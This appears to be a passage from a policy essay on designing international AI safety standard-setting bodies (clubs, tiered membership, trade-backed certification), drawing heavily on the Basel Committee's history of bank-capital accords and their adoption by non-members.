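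The argument also depends on which part of AI safety is in question. A good testing method has to be invented only once, but every country that has a dangerous model must handle it carefully. The need for careful handling everywhere is the no-havens argument again, and the economic label adds nothing to it. Some parts of AI safety aren't public goods. A laboratory can keep a safety technique secret, which makes the technique a club good until it is published. The laboratory may want secrecy because, as Blomquist and colleagues note, some safety work also makes models more capable.

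The public-good argument is stronger on the question of who decides what to produce. Blomquist and colleagues expect that great powers acting alone might set standards that mainly serve their own interests and preserve their technological lead. Without coordination, those powers could also race each other and lose some of the safety they had supplied. Poorer countries have a particular stake in the choice, since safety requirements could hold back uses of AI that reduce poverty. A country hoping for AI-assisted clinics may find a rule too restrictive that suits a country worried about biological weapons. Koremenos and colleagues conjectured that disputes over which agreement to choose favour wider membership, and this is such a dispute.

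### What supporters asked for in 2026

Governments and UN officials made several proposals in 2026, but few of them would create a technical standard-setter.

Singapore came closest, in Balakrishnan's speech of 26 September. He said that countries "must explore all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention, such as the UN's climate convention, is a broad treaty that sets principles, creates institutions and usually leaves the details to later agreements, so this one could produce little more than a regular conference. But Balakrishnan added that the world "may also need" an institution to set common technical standards for AI. His examples were the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which deals with global telecommunications, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees the safe and peaceful use of nuclear technology.

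The ITU can rely partly on the self-interest of telecommunications companies, which have a commercial reason to follow a common standard because their networks have to connect. AI developers gain much less from matching each other's safety tests, so a safety body modelled on the ITU could rely less on self-interest. The IAEA sets standards and also inspects nuclear sites, so a body modelled on it would need access to AI laboratories as well as a committee of engineers.

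As a small state, Singapore has an obvious interest in settling such matters at the UN. A year earlier, Balakrishnan had called the UN "the only game in town" where all 193 member states were represented (Baharudin, 2025, *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore*). Singapore's interest doesn't make his argument wrong, any more than an American interest in a coalition of democracies refutes the case for one.

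Singapore also joined a declaration led by Finland and Norway that calls for binding international oversight of frontier models by governments. In September, Garekar reported that more than 20 countries and the European Union supported it, and by 20 November Gill counted 32 states and the European Commission. Binding oversight would require standards, but a government could sign the declaration without deciding who should write them.

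The UN and Barbados then held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of the processors that run AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. These resources would help countries use a seat on a standards body, but the proposals would not create that body.

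At the end of the summit, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. He wanted it to be globally inclusive, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that need help applying it.

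Much of this is what a standard-setter produces, but Gill had described the framework three days earlier as "not a treaty" and "not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own national systems. It is best understood as a proposal for common standards that leaves open which body would write them. Independent evaluation would be difficult without some permanent organisation, so the framework might lead to one. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to keep governments to the deadline.

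The Global Dialogue is a forum whose delegates met in Geneva to discuss how to set rules. GDN Online reported that the meeting was not intended to produce a treaty. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the Dialogue gives every country a voice in governing AI (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wanted governments to use it to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate risks.

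Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who led the Dialogue's work on safe AI, want the UN to assemble a reference baseline from existing standards. Their sources include the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the safety commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and the engineering standards of the International Organization for Standardization. Collecting these would take much less time than negotiating new ones. But most of the texts came from smaller groups, so countries that joined at the UN stage would be reviewing rules that others had drafted. The two also want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, but a baseline compiled from existing texts can supply only the thresholds that somebody has already agreed on.

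## The case for mixed designs

Mixed designs are meant to let a few willing states set the standard without shutting out everyone else. Governments could admit the willing states first and the others later, or give members different rights. They could also certify any country that meets the standard and restrict trade with those that don't.

### A club that widens

Sequential admission means letting states join an organisation one after another instead of all at once. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued that an organisation that starts with the states most willing to accept strict rules, and admits more reluctant ones later, can reach deeper cooperation than one that includes every state from the start. They also noted that scholars had written much less about admission standards and the order and speed of admission than about why states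 want to cooperate.

In the five-state example, suppose the club of three has already set its standard at 7 when the fourth state, whose ceiling is 3, applies to join. As a founder, that state could have held the standard to 3. Now the founders can offer it a choice between accepting 7 and staying out. After joining, it can't lower the standard, because any founder can object.

Consensus also lets the new member block any increase above 7, which is a drawback for AI because a safety test written this year may miss what next year's models can do. Majority voting avoids this problem, but the founders then have to limit how many reluctant states they admit. The three founders would keep their majority with two reluctant members, but four could outvote them and lower the standard.

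The fourth state will want to join only if membership is worth more to it than the stricter rule costs. Suppose each point above a state's ceiling costs it 1 a year, while access to each member's market is worth 1.6 a year and members deny it to outsiders. Accepting a rule of 7 costs the fourth state 4, and access to three markets brings it 4.8, so it joins. The fifth state, with a ceiling of 1, faces a cost of 6. Three markets would not be enough, but once the fourth state has joined, four markets bring 6.4, so the fifth joins too. If access were worth only 1.2 per market, both states would stay out unless the members paid part of the cost of joining.

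Starting small may also help negotiations in a larger group. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a small agreement can serve as an outside option. A reluctant government has less to gain from holding up a global deal if it knows the others can go ahead without it.

The founders may never admit new members. Privileged access to chips would attract outsiders, but it can also make existing members want to exclude them, because each new member shares the privilege. A club concerned only with safety has less reason to exclude others, because every new member that complies makes the existing ones safer. But a founder may still refuse a rival for reasons unrelated to safety.

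The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, has expanded but is deadlocked over two applicants. Governments formed it in 1974, after India's first nuclear test. It has grown to 48 governments and decides by consensus, according to the Atlantic Council's *India and the NSG*. India and Pakistan applied in 2016, but the group never agreed to admit either, according to the Arms Control Association's *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* In January 2026 India was still seeking membership, against opposition from China and some European states, according to the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026).

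Under consensus, every admission adds a government that can refuse the next applicant, so a club may find it harder to admit new members as it grows. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group only in 2004, and it can now block India. India's opponents can say that the group is upholding its standards, because India has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A club that admitted everyone who asked would also lose the advantage of sequential admission.

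A club can widen, as the Basel Committee did when it took in many new members in 2009. The founders of an AI club could make this more likely by writing the entry test into the founding agreement, having someone other than the members check whether an applicant passes, and letting two thirds of members approve admission. If they won't accept those terms at the start, when outsiders' cooperation is worth most to them, their promise to widen later deserves little trust.

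### Ranks of membership

Under tiered membership, many states join but only some have full rights. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, governments agreed to create an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed membership tiers for the network (Adan, Guest and Araujo, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024) before it first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024.

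| Rank | Who would hold it | Vote | Access and work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established safety institute or equivalent | Yes | All shared resources; leads working groups |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | No | Some resources; joins working groups and observes decisions |
| Observer | Other countries, international bodies, universities and companies | No | Some resources; joins particular projects |

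Ranks let members share some information widely and some narrowly. Institutes lose little by telling everyone how they define an AI incident, but a technique for drawing out a model's hidden abilities could help a rival build a better model. Adan and colleagues would therefore expect core members to have strong cybersecurity. They also suggest that methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. In practice, this would create another rank within the core.

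China is the hardest case. It has important frontier developers, but the United States and its allies might not want it as a full member. Adan and colleagues suggest associate status for the Chinese government, or observer status for particular organisations such as the Shanghai AI Lab. The British hosts of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit did something similar when they invited Chinese officials to only some meetings.

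Distrust among core members could thus place a country with serious safety work below one with much less. Associate rank might still be better for everyone than exclusion, since Chinese experts could point out a flaw in a test before the core adopted it. It is less clear why China would apply a standard it had no vote on. If it would not, the ranks would help the institutes exchange knowledge but do little to widen the standard's use.

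Companies would only be observers. Adan and colleagues want companies' expertise in working groups, but not in a group that sets the network's priorities, because companies might steer the network towards their own interests. The network could also admit only companies that keep the safety commitments they made at the White House and in Seoul, which would give them another reason to do so.

The network doesn't seem to have adopted these ranks. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, lists the same ten members as in 2024, with no division between them. They met in Seoul in July 2026 alongside companies and civil society groups, and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. So the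 network consulted outsiders and agreed on a technical document without formal ranks, but it hasn't added members. It doesn't set standards, and members might want a clearer division of rights if its guidance became the basis for binding rules.

Members in the lower ranks could have little influence over standards. As an associate, Tarsia might get useful benefits, such as free testing software and a place in a working group on lesser-used languages. But if it warned that a draft standard required equipment no Tarsian laboratory owned, the core members could adopt the draft anyway. Tarsia would then have about as much influence as an outsider commenting on a Basel draft, while the core could cite its participation as evidence of wide support.

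Lower-tier membership is more valuable to a country if it can move up to a higher tier. The Antarctic Treaty has 58 parties, but only those with consultative status take part in decisions. GMA News' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* reports that the 2026 meeting brought together the 12 original signatories and 17 other countries that do substantial research in Antarctica, so most of the states with a say in decisions were not original signatories.

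Promotion has since become much harder. Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all applied for consultative status at the Hiroshima meeting in May 2026, and none got it (Ferrada, *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, 2026). Members are supposed to judge applicants only on their scientific capacity (Lowy Institute, *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg*), but Ukraine has blocked Belarus, and China and Russia have blocked Canada, according to the Daily Maverick (2026).

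An objective test thus offers limited protection if each existing member can veto the result. A country with an excellent safety institute could wait years because of a war or a trade dispute. Promoting countries automatically once independent assessors confirmed that they met the test would prevent such delays, but core members would then have to share sensitive material with governments they hadn't chosen. The proposed core rank combines the right to vote on a standard with access to dangerous test results, and members could avoid this problem by separating the two.

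Governments can also open a body to every state but guarantee some of them seats on its governing organ. IMO's Council works partly in this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves places on its board for the ten countries that the outgoing board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule for an AI body, with seats reassigned as countries' abilities change. They think powerful states may refuse to take part without extra influence, though granting it may make the body less legitimate.

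### Certification backed by trade

Trager and colleagues would rely on markets more than on membership. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions. It would check whether a country regulates its developers properly instead of inspecting the developers itself. Any country could seek a certificate. They leave open whether the IAIO should belong to the UN, be an independent non-profit or combine public and private members.

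The IAIO would first work with national regulators on a minimum standard. Under one version, a certified country would have to license firms that train models using more than a set amount of computing, the development and release of those models, and large data centres. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms. The threshold would need regular revision as algorithms became more efficient.

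Auditors would then check whether the country's regulator had written the standard into law and could enforce it. The model for this is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded to fight money laundering. FATF assesses how well each country achieves 11 outcomes and puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. If a small country couldn't afford its own inspectors, it could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, but it would still have to punish any that broke the rules.

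Certified countries would enforce the standard by refusing imports that depended on AI from uncertified ones. If a Tarsian company sold fruit-sorting software built on a model trained in an uncertified country, for example, certified countries would block the software until the company switched to a model from a certified country. Certified countries could also stop exporting advanced chips to uncertified ones, which would make it harder to build a frontier model there.

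Governments often avoid punishing each other because punishment also hurts the country that imposes it, and each would prefer that another did it. Trager and colleagues propose making the trade limits a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying from uncertified developers would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would need to act together to stop it.

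Having each country supervise its own developers also protects secrets, because foreign inspectors would not enter the laboratories. But writing a good standard may require knowledge that only the leading developers have. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could consider a standard that a government recommended without explaining the technical reason, though they admit that others might find it less persuasive.

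The scheme depends heavily on the largest markets. Suppose a country saves 30 a year by not regulating its developers, who earn 50 a year from foreign sales. If certified countries account for 80% of those sales, losing them would cost 40, so the country is better off regulating. If a market that accounts for 30% of those sales then leaves the scheme, the threatened loss falls to 25, and the country can do better by dropping its rules. The country's departure then reduces the pressure on everyone else. Trager and colleagues warn of such a cascade and think a few key markets could set it off.

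Automatic penalties may make this worse. If the United States or China lost its certificate, every other certified country would have to cut itself off from some of the world's most useful AI or give up its own certificate. Many would probably prefer to change the rule. The auditors would know this, so they might hesitate to fail a large country. Like a climate club's tariffs, certification is therefore likely to work best on smaller countries, but companies currently train most frontier models in larger ones.

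Trager and colleagues point to encouraging records in other fields. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although they concede that it is hard to tell how much money laundering this prevented. They also note that in 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that established the International Civil Aviation Organization. But they accept that the great powers' interests were more closely aligned on aviation and nuclear power than they are on AI.

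Trade limits also work less well on software than on ships. A port official can detain a ship, but a customs officer can't easily tell where a developer trained the model inside a product, and copied models cross borders without passing through customs. Neither an import ban nor a customer's kill switch can stop an AI agent attacking from abroad. Export limits on chips could reduce that risk, but not from models that are already running.

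World trade rules are probably a smaller obstacle. They let governments restrict trade to protect life or security, and Trager and colleagues expect well-designed limits to comply. A restriction would have to contribute to its aim, and there must be no reasonable alternative that does less harm to trade. An agreed international standard would help by making the limits look less like protection for domestic companies.

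Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the scheme and use their trade rules to draw in others. The club would then widen as applicants passed an audit, with no vote on each one. Rules could also be stricter in some countries than in others, since Trager and colleagues expect that aligned countries might add tougher rules to a global minimum. But if the United States and China each started a scheme with its own allies, Tarsia's software company might need models that both schemes accepted.

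## Does a small group agree sooner and on stricter rules? The Basel Committee before and after 2009

The Basel Committee reached two major agreements on bank capital while it had at most thirteen member jurisdictions, and two more after it doubled in size. Because it dealt with the same subject throughout and always worked by consensus, its record is a better test of the case for a small club than the climate talks are. But it doubled during a global financial crisis that would probably have changed its rules anyway.

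### What a member agrees to

The Basel Committee's Charter ties admission to the importance of a country's banking sector. It sets no minimum size for that sector and no test of how well a country supervises its banks, so existing members have a lot of discretion. The Committee reviews its membership periodically. Its chair can invite observers, who attend meetings but don't count towards the consensus.

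The Committee usually meets three times a year, and each member sends one senior official with the authority to commit the institution. Members agree to put the standards into domestic rules, to let one another review the result, and to promote global stability and "not solely national interests". The standards are minimums, so a country may set stricter rules. If a country can't copy the text literally, it should get as close as possible to the same outcome.

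### From thirteen jurisdictions to 28

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich countries, set up the Committee at the end of 1974 after the German bank Herstatt failed. In a note on its history, the Basel Committee (2001) listed members from thirteen countries, ten of them European: Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

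Excluded countries objected. *From failure to failure* (Lall 2012) describes a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002 at which five large developing countries protested about the accord then under negotiation. The Committee's chairman accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". Around the same time, a group of Asia-Pacific central banks suggested an alternative committee. According to *Emerging Countries in Global Financial Standard Setting* (Walter 2019), the idea came to nothing, partly because Andrew Crockett, head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), courted the Asian central banks and opened an office in Hong Kong.

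The financial crisis led the Basel Committee to widen its membership, which the protests had not done. In November 2008 the United States invited the G7 and 13 other countries to a summit of G20 leaders in Washington, where the leaders called on the main standard-setting bodies to review their membership. In March the Basel Committee (2009) invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia. In June the Basel Committee (2009) invited the five remaining G20 countries, Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, together with Hong Kong and Singapore. All joined, bringing the membership to 27 jurisdictions.

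The Basel Committee expanded again in 2014 but didn't add another country. The European Union, represented by the European Central Bank and its supervisory arm, is the only one of the Committee's 28 current jurisdictions that wasn't a member in June 2009.

The Committee's chairman, Nout Wellink, said in March 2009 that the new members would help it strengthen regulation worldwide, and the June announcement added that they would help carry out financial reforms. Neither reason explains why the Committee chose these countries. Its top staff official was more direct in American Banker's *Basel III Point Man Answers Critics of the Capital Rules*, saying that it "made sense to align our membership with the G-20".

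The size of a country's banking sector can't have been the only test. Walter reports that by 2018 credit in China had reached 205% of national output, compared with 23% in Argentina, yet both had joined in 2009. Hong Kong and Singapore are outside the G20, so they were more likely invited because of their importance as financial centres. The Committee expanded mainly because heads of government asked it to, not because applicants had passed an entry test.

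The newcomers have since shown little interest in admitting others. Most of the officials from emerging countries whom Walter asked preferred to keep the membership as it was and consult their neighbours through regional groups. They valued the prestige of a small body and what they learned there. Admitting new members may therefore add to the opposition to further expansion. But the Committee may already include most of the countries it needs. Its members account for over 90% of global banking assets, according to *Basel Committee at 50* (Das and Byres, 2024).

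The BIS suspended the Russian central bank's access to its meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Basel Committee's Charter has no procedure for expelling a member, apart from the periodic review, but the BIS, as host, can exclude a member from meetings. Because the Committee decides by consensus, this also removes a potential objector.

The suspension wasn't a penalty for breaking Basel rules. Walter describes Russia as a member that kept adopting the standards under earlier Western sanctions, and quotes its central bank governor as saying that "sanctions are not a reason for our banks to be less financially stable". Exclusion would also be a weak way to enforce the rules, because the Committee publishes its standards and Russia can follow or ignore them as easily as before. It has lost access to the private discussions, including early news of trouble in other countries' banks and advice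 on cyber risks, which the Bank of Russia had said it found useful. This fits Koremenos and colleagues' argument that exclusion works only when members can withhold the benefit.

### How long each accord took

The four agreements took very different amounts of time. The dates come from the Basel Committee's own history, except for the start of the 2010 talks, which comes from Lall.

| Agreement | Jurisdictions | Starting point | Agreed | Time taken |
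|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | No more than 13 | Consultation paper, December 1987 | July 1988 | 7 months |
| Basel II | 13 | First proposal, June 1999 | June 2004 | 5 years |
| Basel III | 27 | First proposals, December 2009 | December 2010 | 1 year |
| Completion of Basel III | 28 by the end | Work on risk calculations, from 2011 | 2017 | About 6 years |

The small and large Committees each reached one quick agreement and one slow one, but the starting points aren't strictly comparable. The Committee had been worried about falling capital since the early 1980s, so the work behind Basel I took much longer than seven months. The 2017 package has no single first proposal, because the Committee worked on the parts separately.

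Outside pressure explains the two quick agreements better than size does. According to Lall, American regulators in the 1980s wanted to protect their banks from Japanese competitors that held less capital. Walter cites research suggesting that the United States threatened to shut Japanese banks out of New York and London. In September 2009 the G20 gave the Committee until the end of 2010 to write new rules, and the Committee met the deadline.

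The two slow agreements dealt with the harder subject of how a bank should measure the riskiness of what it owns. Basel II let large banks use their own mathematical models for this, and the 2017 package restricted those models. The 2010 agreement was quick partly because it left the models largely unchanged. The leaders at Copenhagen had also agreed quickly by postponing the hardest question.

Size may still have had some effect. If each jurisdiction independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a draft, expanding from 13 to 27 jurisdictions would lower the chance of no objections from 88% to 76%. An effect that small could easily go unnoticed in four negotiations. We also can't infer much from these negotiations about a body of 190 members.

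### The small club's loosest accord

Basel I required a bank to hold capital equal to 8% of its assets after weighting them for risk. A loan to a company counted in full, so a bank that lent 100 million needed 8 million in capital. Government bonds had a weight of zero, so they required no capital. Loans to all companies had the same weight, so a bank could lend to riskier companies at higher interest without holding more capital.

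The Committee announced in 1998 that it would replace this system. It wanted the new one to keep at least as much capital in the banking system as the old, but it didn't achieve this. Its members, thirteen rich countries that met in private and decided by consensus, loosened the rules for the biggest banks. According to a study by American regulators that Lall cites, banks using their own models under Basel II would see their minimum requirement fall by 15.5% on average. In a 2006 study by the Committee, the fall for such banks was as large as 26.7%, while requirements for banks on the standard method rose by 1.7%.

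Lall attributes this to lobbying by large international banks. Lall used process tracing, which reconstructs the steps leading to a decision, drawing on Committee papers, press releases and interviews. By November 1997, before the official review began, the Institute of International Finance, a lobby group for large banks, was already asking for the use of internal models. The Institute had personal ties to the Committee, as a former Committee chairman had helped to found it.

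Regulators were at first sceptical of using the banks' own ratings. Bank of England economists saw "significant hurdles", and the first consultation paper gave the idea only a few paragraphs. But by mid-2000, according to Lall, every member of the Committee had accepted it. Small banks found out from the second draft in 2001, when large banks had already spent heavily on the new systems and regulators wanted to finish. An official of an American community bank association told Lall that the modelling approach "was already set in stone".

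The rules on securities made from bundles of loans followed a similar course. The Committee first proposed to count the highest-rated securities at 20% of their value, so that holdings of 100 million would require 1.6 million in capital. After the industry objected, it cut this figure to 7% for banks using their own models, which reduced the required capital to 560,000. Such securities later caused some of the largest losses of the crisis.

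Lall finds that what the industry got closely matches what it asked for, but regulators may sometimes have agreed with the banks for reasons of their own. Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, studied the same negotiations using archives and interviews with participants. He found that the lobbyists had unprecedented access but didn't always get what they wanted, and that their influence sometimes made rules stricter.

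*Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young 2010), a doctoral thesis, compared international lobbying campaigns with national ones in Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It combined process tracing, regression and a method for finding combinations of conditions behind an outcome. No single condition was enough for a campaign to succeed, and conflict between businesses strongly affected the result. These findings make it hard to accept that the banks simply captured the Committee, but Lall's account of the internal models remains persuasive, because large banks wanted the models and their smaller rivals objected too late.

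Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, used leaked reports to compare the positions that British, American, German, French and Japanese regulators took on issues in Basel II and III with banks' published responses. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's largest banks opposed it. The views of smaller banks made no difference, even in countries where those banks together had a larger share of the market.

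The researchers also analysed about 2,000 speeches and found that regulators changed their tone when a proposal threatened their largest banks. In October 2015 a senior official at Germany's central bank called the output floor, a proposed limit on banks' models, "a reasonable approach". About a year later, the same official listed avoiding the floor among Germany's main aims.

The Committee diluted or seriously delayed proposals on 11 of the 30 issues in the study. It was more likely to do so when a proposal would hurt one country's big banks more than another's. The United States and the United Kingdom resisted rules that affected investment banks, while European regulators blocked many of the proposals for higher capital.

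This weakens the argument that a small group of like-minded states will accept stricter rules. All five countries were rich democracies and long-standing members, but each had different banks to protect. Under consensus, the rule could be no stricter than the most reluctant of them would accept, as in the five-state example. The study can't show whether the newcomers made this worse, because it doesn't include any.

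### Did enlargement weaken Basel III?

The larger Committee agreed on stricter rules than the smaller one had. Basel III raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, and an extra buffer brought the total to 7%. The Committee also narrowed the definition of capital, required banks to hold assets they could sell quickly in a crisis, and introduced a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets, without risk weights.

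Lall still counts Basel III as a failure, because the final version fell well short of the first proposals. Governments had been willing to act while the public was angry, but growth resumed in 2010 and the details went back to the Committee's closed working groups. The Institute of International Finance warned that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015. A study by the Committee and the Financial Stability Board put the loss at 0.38% over five years. Even so, the Committee set the leverage ratio at only 3%, which lets a bank own assets worth 33 times its capital. It also gave banks until 2019 to meet the new minimum in full.

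Lall wrote before the Committee finished its work. The 2017 package revised the leverage ratio, added an extra margin for the largest banks and included the output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. The lobbyists had won delays and concessions on some points, but they did not block these measures permanently.

None of this proves that enlargement made the rules stricter. The crisis led the G20 to demand both more members and more capital, so both would have happened even if neither had affected the other. The small Committee had been slow to act on capital. Lall points out that it changed nothing in Basel II from when the crisis began in 2007 until July 2009, by which time the G20 had intervened.

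Looking at who objected is a better way to find an effect. If the newcomers had weakened Basel III, the main disputes should have been between them and the older members. But Walter found that the sharpest conflicts over the new capital and liquidity rules were between the United States and Europe, as in earlier negotiations.

The newcomers helped soften some rules. Between 2009 and 2011, emerging countries worried that new risk weights would make it more expensive to finance trade, and the Committee met their concerns. It also considered making banks hold capital against their own government's bonds, but reported in 2017 that members couldn't agree. National authorities can therefore still give government bonds in their own currency a zero risk weight. Some older members sided with the newcomers in both cases, so a committee of thirteen might have done the same.

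The Committee also published more standards. Walter's annual count peaked in 2014 and then stayed well above its pre-crisis level. Individual standards grew longer too. The one on market risk went from 56 pages in 1996 to 136 in 2019. These figures suggest that the Committee could still reach agreement, though longer standards aren't necessarily stricter.

In 2012 the Committee started a programme in which members check one another's rules, something the smaller Committee had never done. Das and Byres say that some members resisted it and others thought the reviews too mechanical. Byres is a former secretary general of the Committee and may judge the programme kindly. But its existence is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger membership had settled for looser commitments. Even so, by May 2019 both old and new members had missed deadlines for starting to adopt some of the standards.

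Enlargement therefore seems to have done little to slow or weaken the Committee's work. The crisis may have hidden some harm, since members under pressure from their own leaders had less freedom to obstruct. The newcomers may also have changed little because they had little power.

### What the newcomers gained

Duvvuri Subbarao, governor of India's central bank from 2008 to 2013, later wrote that the advanced economies usually settled a deal among themselves before a meeting and then presented it for approval. In his words, emerging markets had "a vote but not a voice". Another Indian central banker, N. S. Vishwanathan, said in 2017 that this was slowly changing.

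Walter's study, the fullest on the question, quotes both men and draws on public documents and off-the-record conversations with senior officials from advanced and emerging G20 countries. Most emerging members had gained only limited influence. The rules gave them equal standing, but they often lacked the technical staff of richer members. Regulators from one country said they couldn't participate fully in some working groups because they had less detailed data on their own banks. China was an exception. Other participants thought its influence had grown, though not to the level of the United States or the main European members.

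Other researchers are at least as sceptical. Walter cites Chey (2016) among studies suggesting that Western countries still dominate the agreements and put their own financial stability ahead of poorer countries' development. Nine years after the enlargement, Jones and Knaack (2018) likewise concluded in *The Future of Global Financial Regulation* that financial standards tend to reflect the priorities of advanced economies.

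The choice of leaders follows the same pattern. All ten chairs that the Basel Committee lists for 1974 to 2024 came from European central banks or the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Newcomers have done better at the level below, where officials from Mexico, Hong Kong and South Africa now co-chair three of the four permanent groups. Hong Kong's group develops the standards. A co-chair can influence which drafts reach the full Committee, so these posts could matter more than a final vote.

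The emerging members had little influence, but by 2019 none had left or threatened to leave, and they hadn't set up a rival body as they had in development finance. Walter argues that they stayed to learn. Their officials could watch experienced regulators at work and hear about problems in large countries that might spread to their own. Indonesian officials said they learned even from discussions that went well beyond their country's current needs. Members also kept a good deal of freedom in how they applied the standards at home.

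Officials who still attend the meetings have reasons to speak well of them, and Subbarao made his harshest remarks after leaving office. But the officials spoke to Walter off the record, which should have made complaining easier. In any case, Walter's findings limit what the enlargement can prove, because a body can admit fourteen more jurisdictions without slowing down if the newcomers mostly listen. If all 27 had pressed their own interests as hard as the United States and Germany did, the Committee might have taken much longer over Basel III, or agreed on less.

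### Does a wider treaty have to be a weaker one?

The Basel record covers only four accords, but research on other agreements offers some check on it. Bernauer and colleagues used more than 200 global environmental treaties dating from 1950 onwards to test whether stricter treaties attract fewer members. Treaties with more specific obligations had slightly fewer ratifications, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference either. The researchers concluded that governments don't necessarily have to water down a treaty to attract more members.

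The study tests whether strict terms keep countries out, whereas the question for the Basel Committee is whether adding members makes the terms less strict. Negotiators may also leave out any obligation they expect to drive governments away, in which case the treaties in the sample would show little sign of a trade-off between strictness and membership, even if it had influenced every draft. Ratifying a treaty is also much easier than carrying it out.

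In Gilligan's bargaining model, the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules disappears once members can choose different levels. The paper includes no statistical test of the model. Basel standards allow different levels only above the minimum. India, for example, set its capital requirements slightly higher than Basel III does. A more reluctant member can still hold down the minimum for everyone, so Gilligan's result applies only partly to the Committee.

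The order in which countries join may matter more than how many join. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the members of a large founding group have goals too different for them to agree on deep cooperation. They don't expect the same problem in follow-up agreements. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a related case for starting with the states most willing to accept strict rules.

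The Basel Committee's history fits this argument fairly well. Its newer members joined after the founders had settled the basic method of measuring capital, and they had already adopted earlier Basel standards at home. They could therefore argue about the risk weight for trade finance without reopening the question of whether to have risk weights. The same 27 jurisdictions might have found it much harder to agree on Basel I in 1988, when there was no common method to start from.

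## Do excluded countries follow rules they did not write? Basel standards outside the membership

Countries outside the Basel Committee have not promised to apply its standards, yet nearly all their supervisors use some version of them. Such non-member adoption could make a club much easier to defend, because the founders can keep the group small and still influence banks in most of the world. But a supervisor can copy a rule without enforcing it, and a rule that suits a bank in New York may be a poor fit for a Tarsian bank.

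### How much non-members have adopted

The Financial Stability Institute, which the Committee and the Bank for International Settlements set up to help supervisors apply the standards, surveyed 100 non-member jurisdictions in May 2018. *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (Hohl, Sison and colleagues, 2018) reports that all 100 had adopted some version of the capital rules.

| Region | On Basel III | Share on Basel III | On Basel II | On Basel I | Surveyed |
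|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 31 | 94% | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| Middle East | 9 | 82% | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Asia | 8 | 44% | 3 | 7 | 18 |
| Africa | 6 | 40% | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 6 | 26% | 1 | 16 | 23 |
| All regions | 60 | 60% | 10 | 30 | 100 |

A country could count as having adopted Basel III without implementing all of it. It needed only the Basel III definition of capital, the minimum capital ratios, and at least two of Basel II's methods for measuring credit, market and operational risk. Many countries left out the rest. Only 54 of the 100 had adopted the liquidity coverage ratio, which makes banks hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. Sixteen had the leverage ratio, and 15 had a rule that pushes banks towards longer-term funding. All but three had changed the capital rules, though not always to soften them, and 18 of the Basel III countries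 set higher minimum ratios than the Committee did.

Including European countries makes non-member adoption look more voluntary than it was. Of the 33 European countries, 23 follow EU law, which contains Basel III, and the EU has its own seat on the Committee. Among the 77 countries outside this group of 23, 37 had adopted Basel III, a little under half.

A looser definition gives a much higher number. The Global Solutions Initiative reports that in 2015, 81 of 100 non-members were implementing parts of Basel III or preparing to. The lower figure of 60 for 2018 probably reflects the stricter test rather than countries abandoning the rules.

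Poor countries have adopted the least of the Basel standards. The World Bank's *Standards in Finance* cites a 2016 survey of 134 countries, including Committee members, in which 84% of high-income countries and about a third of lower-middle-income ones used Basel III. No low-income country did, and almost two thirds of them were still on Basel I.

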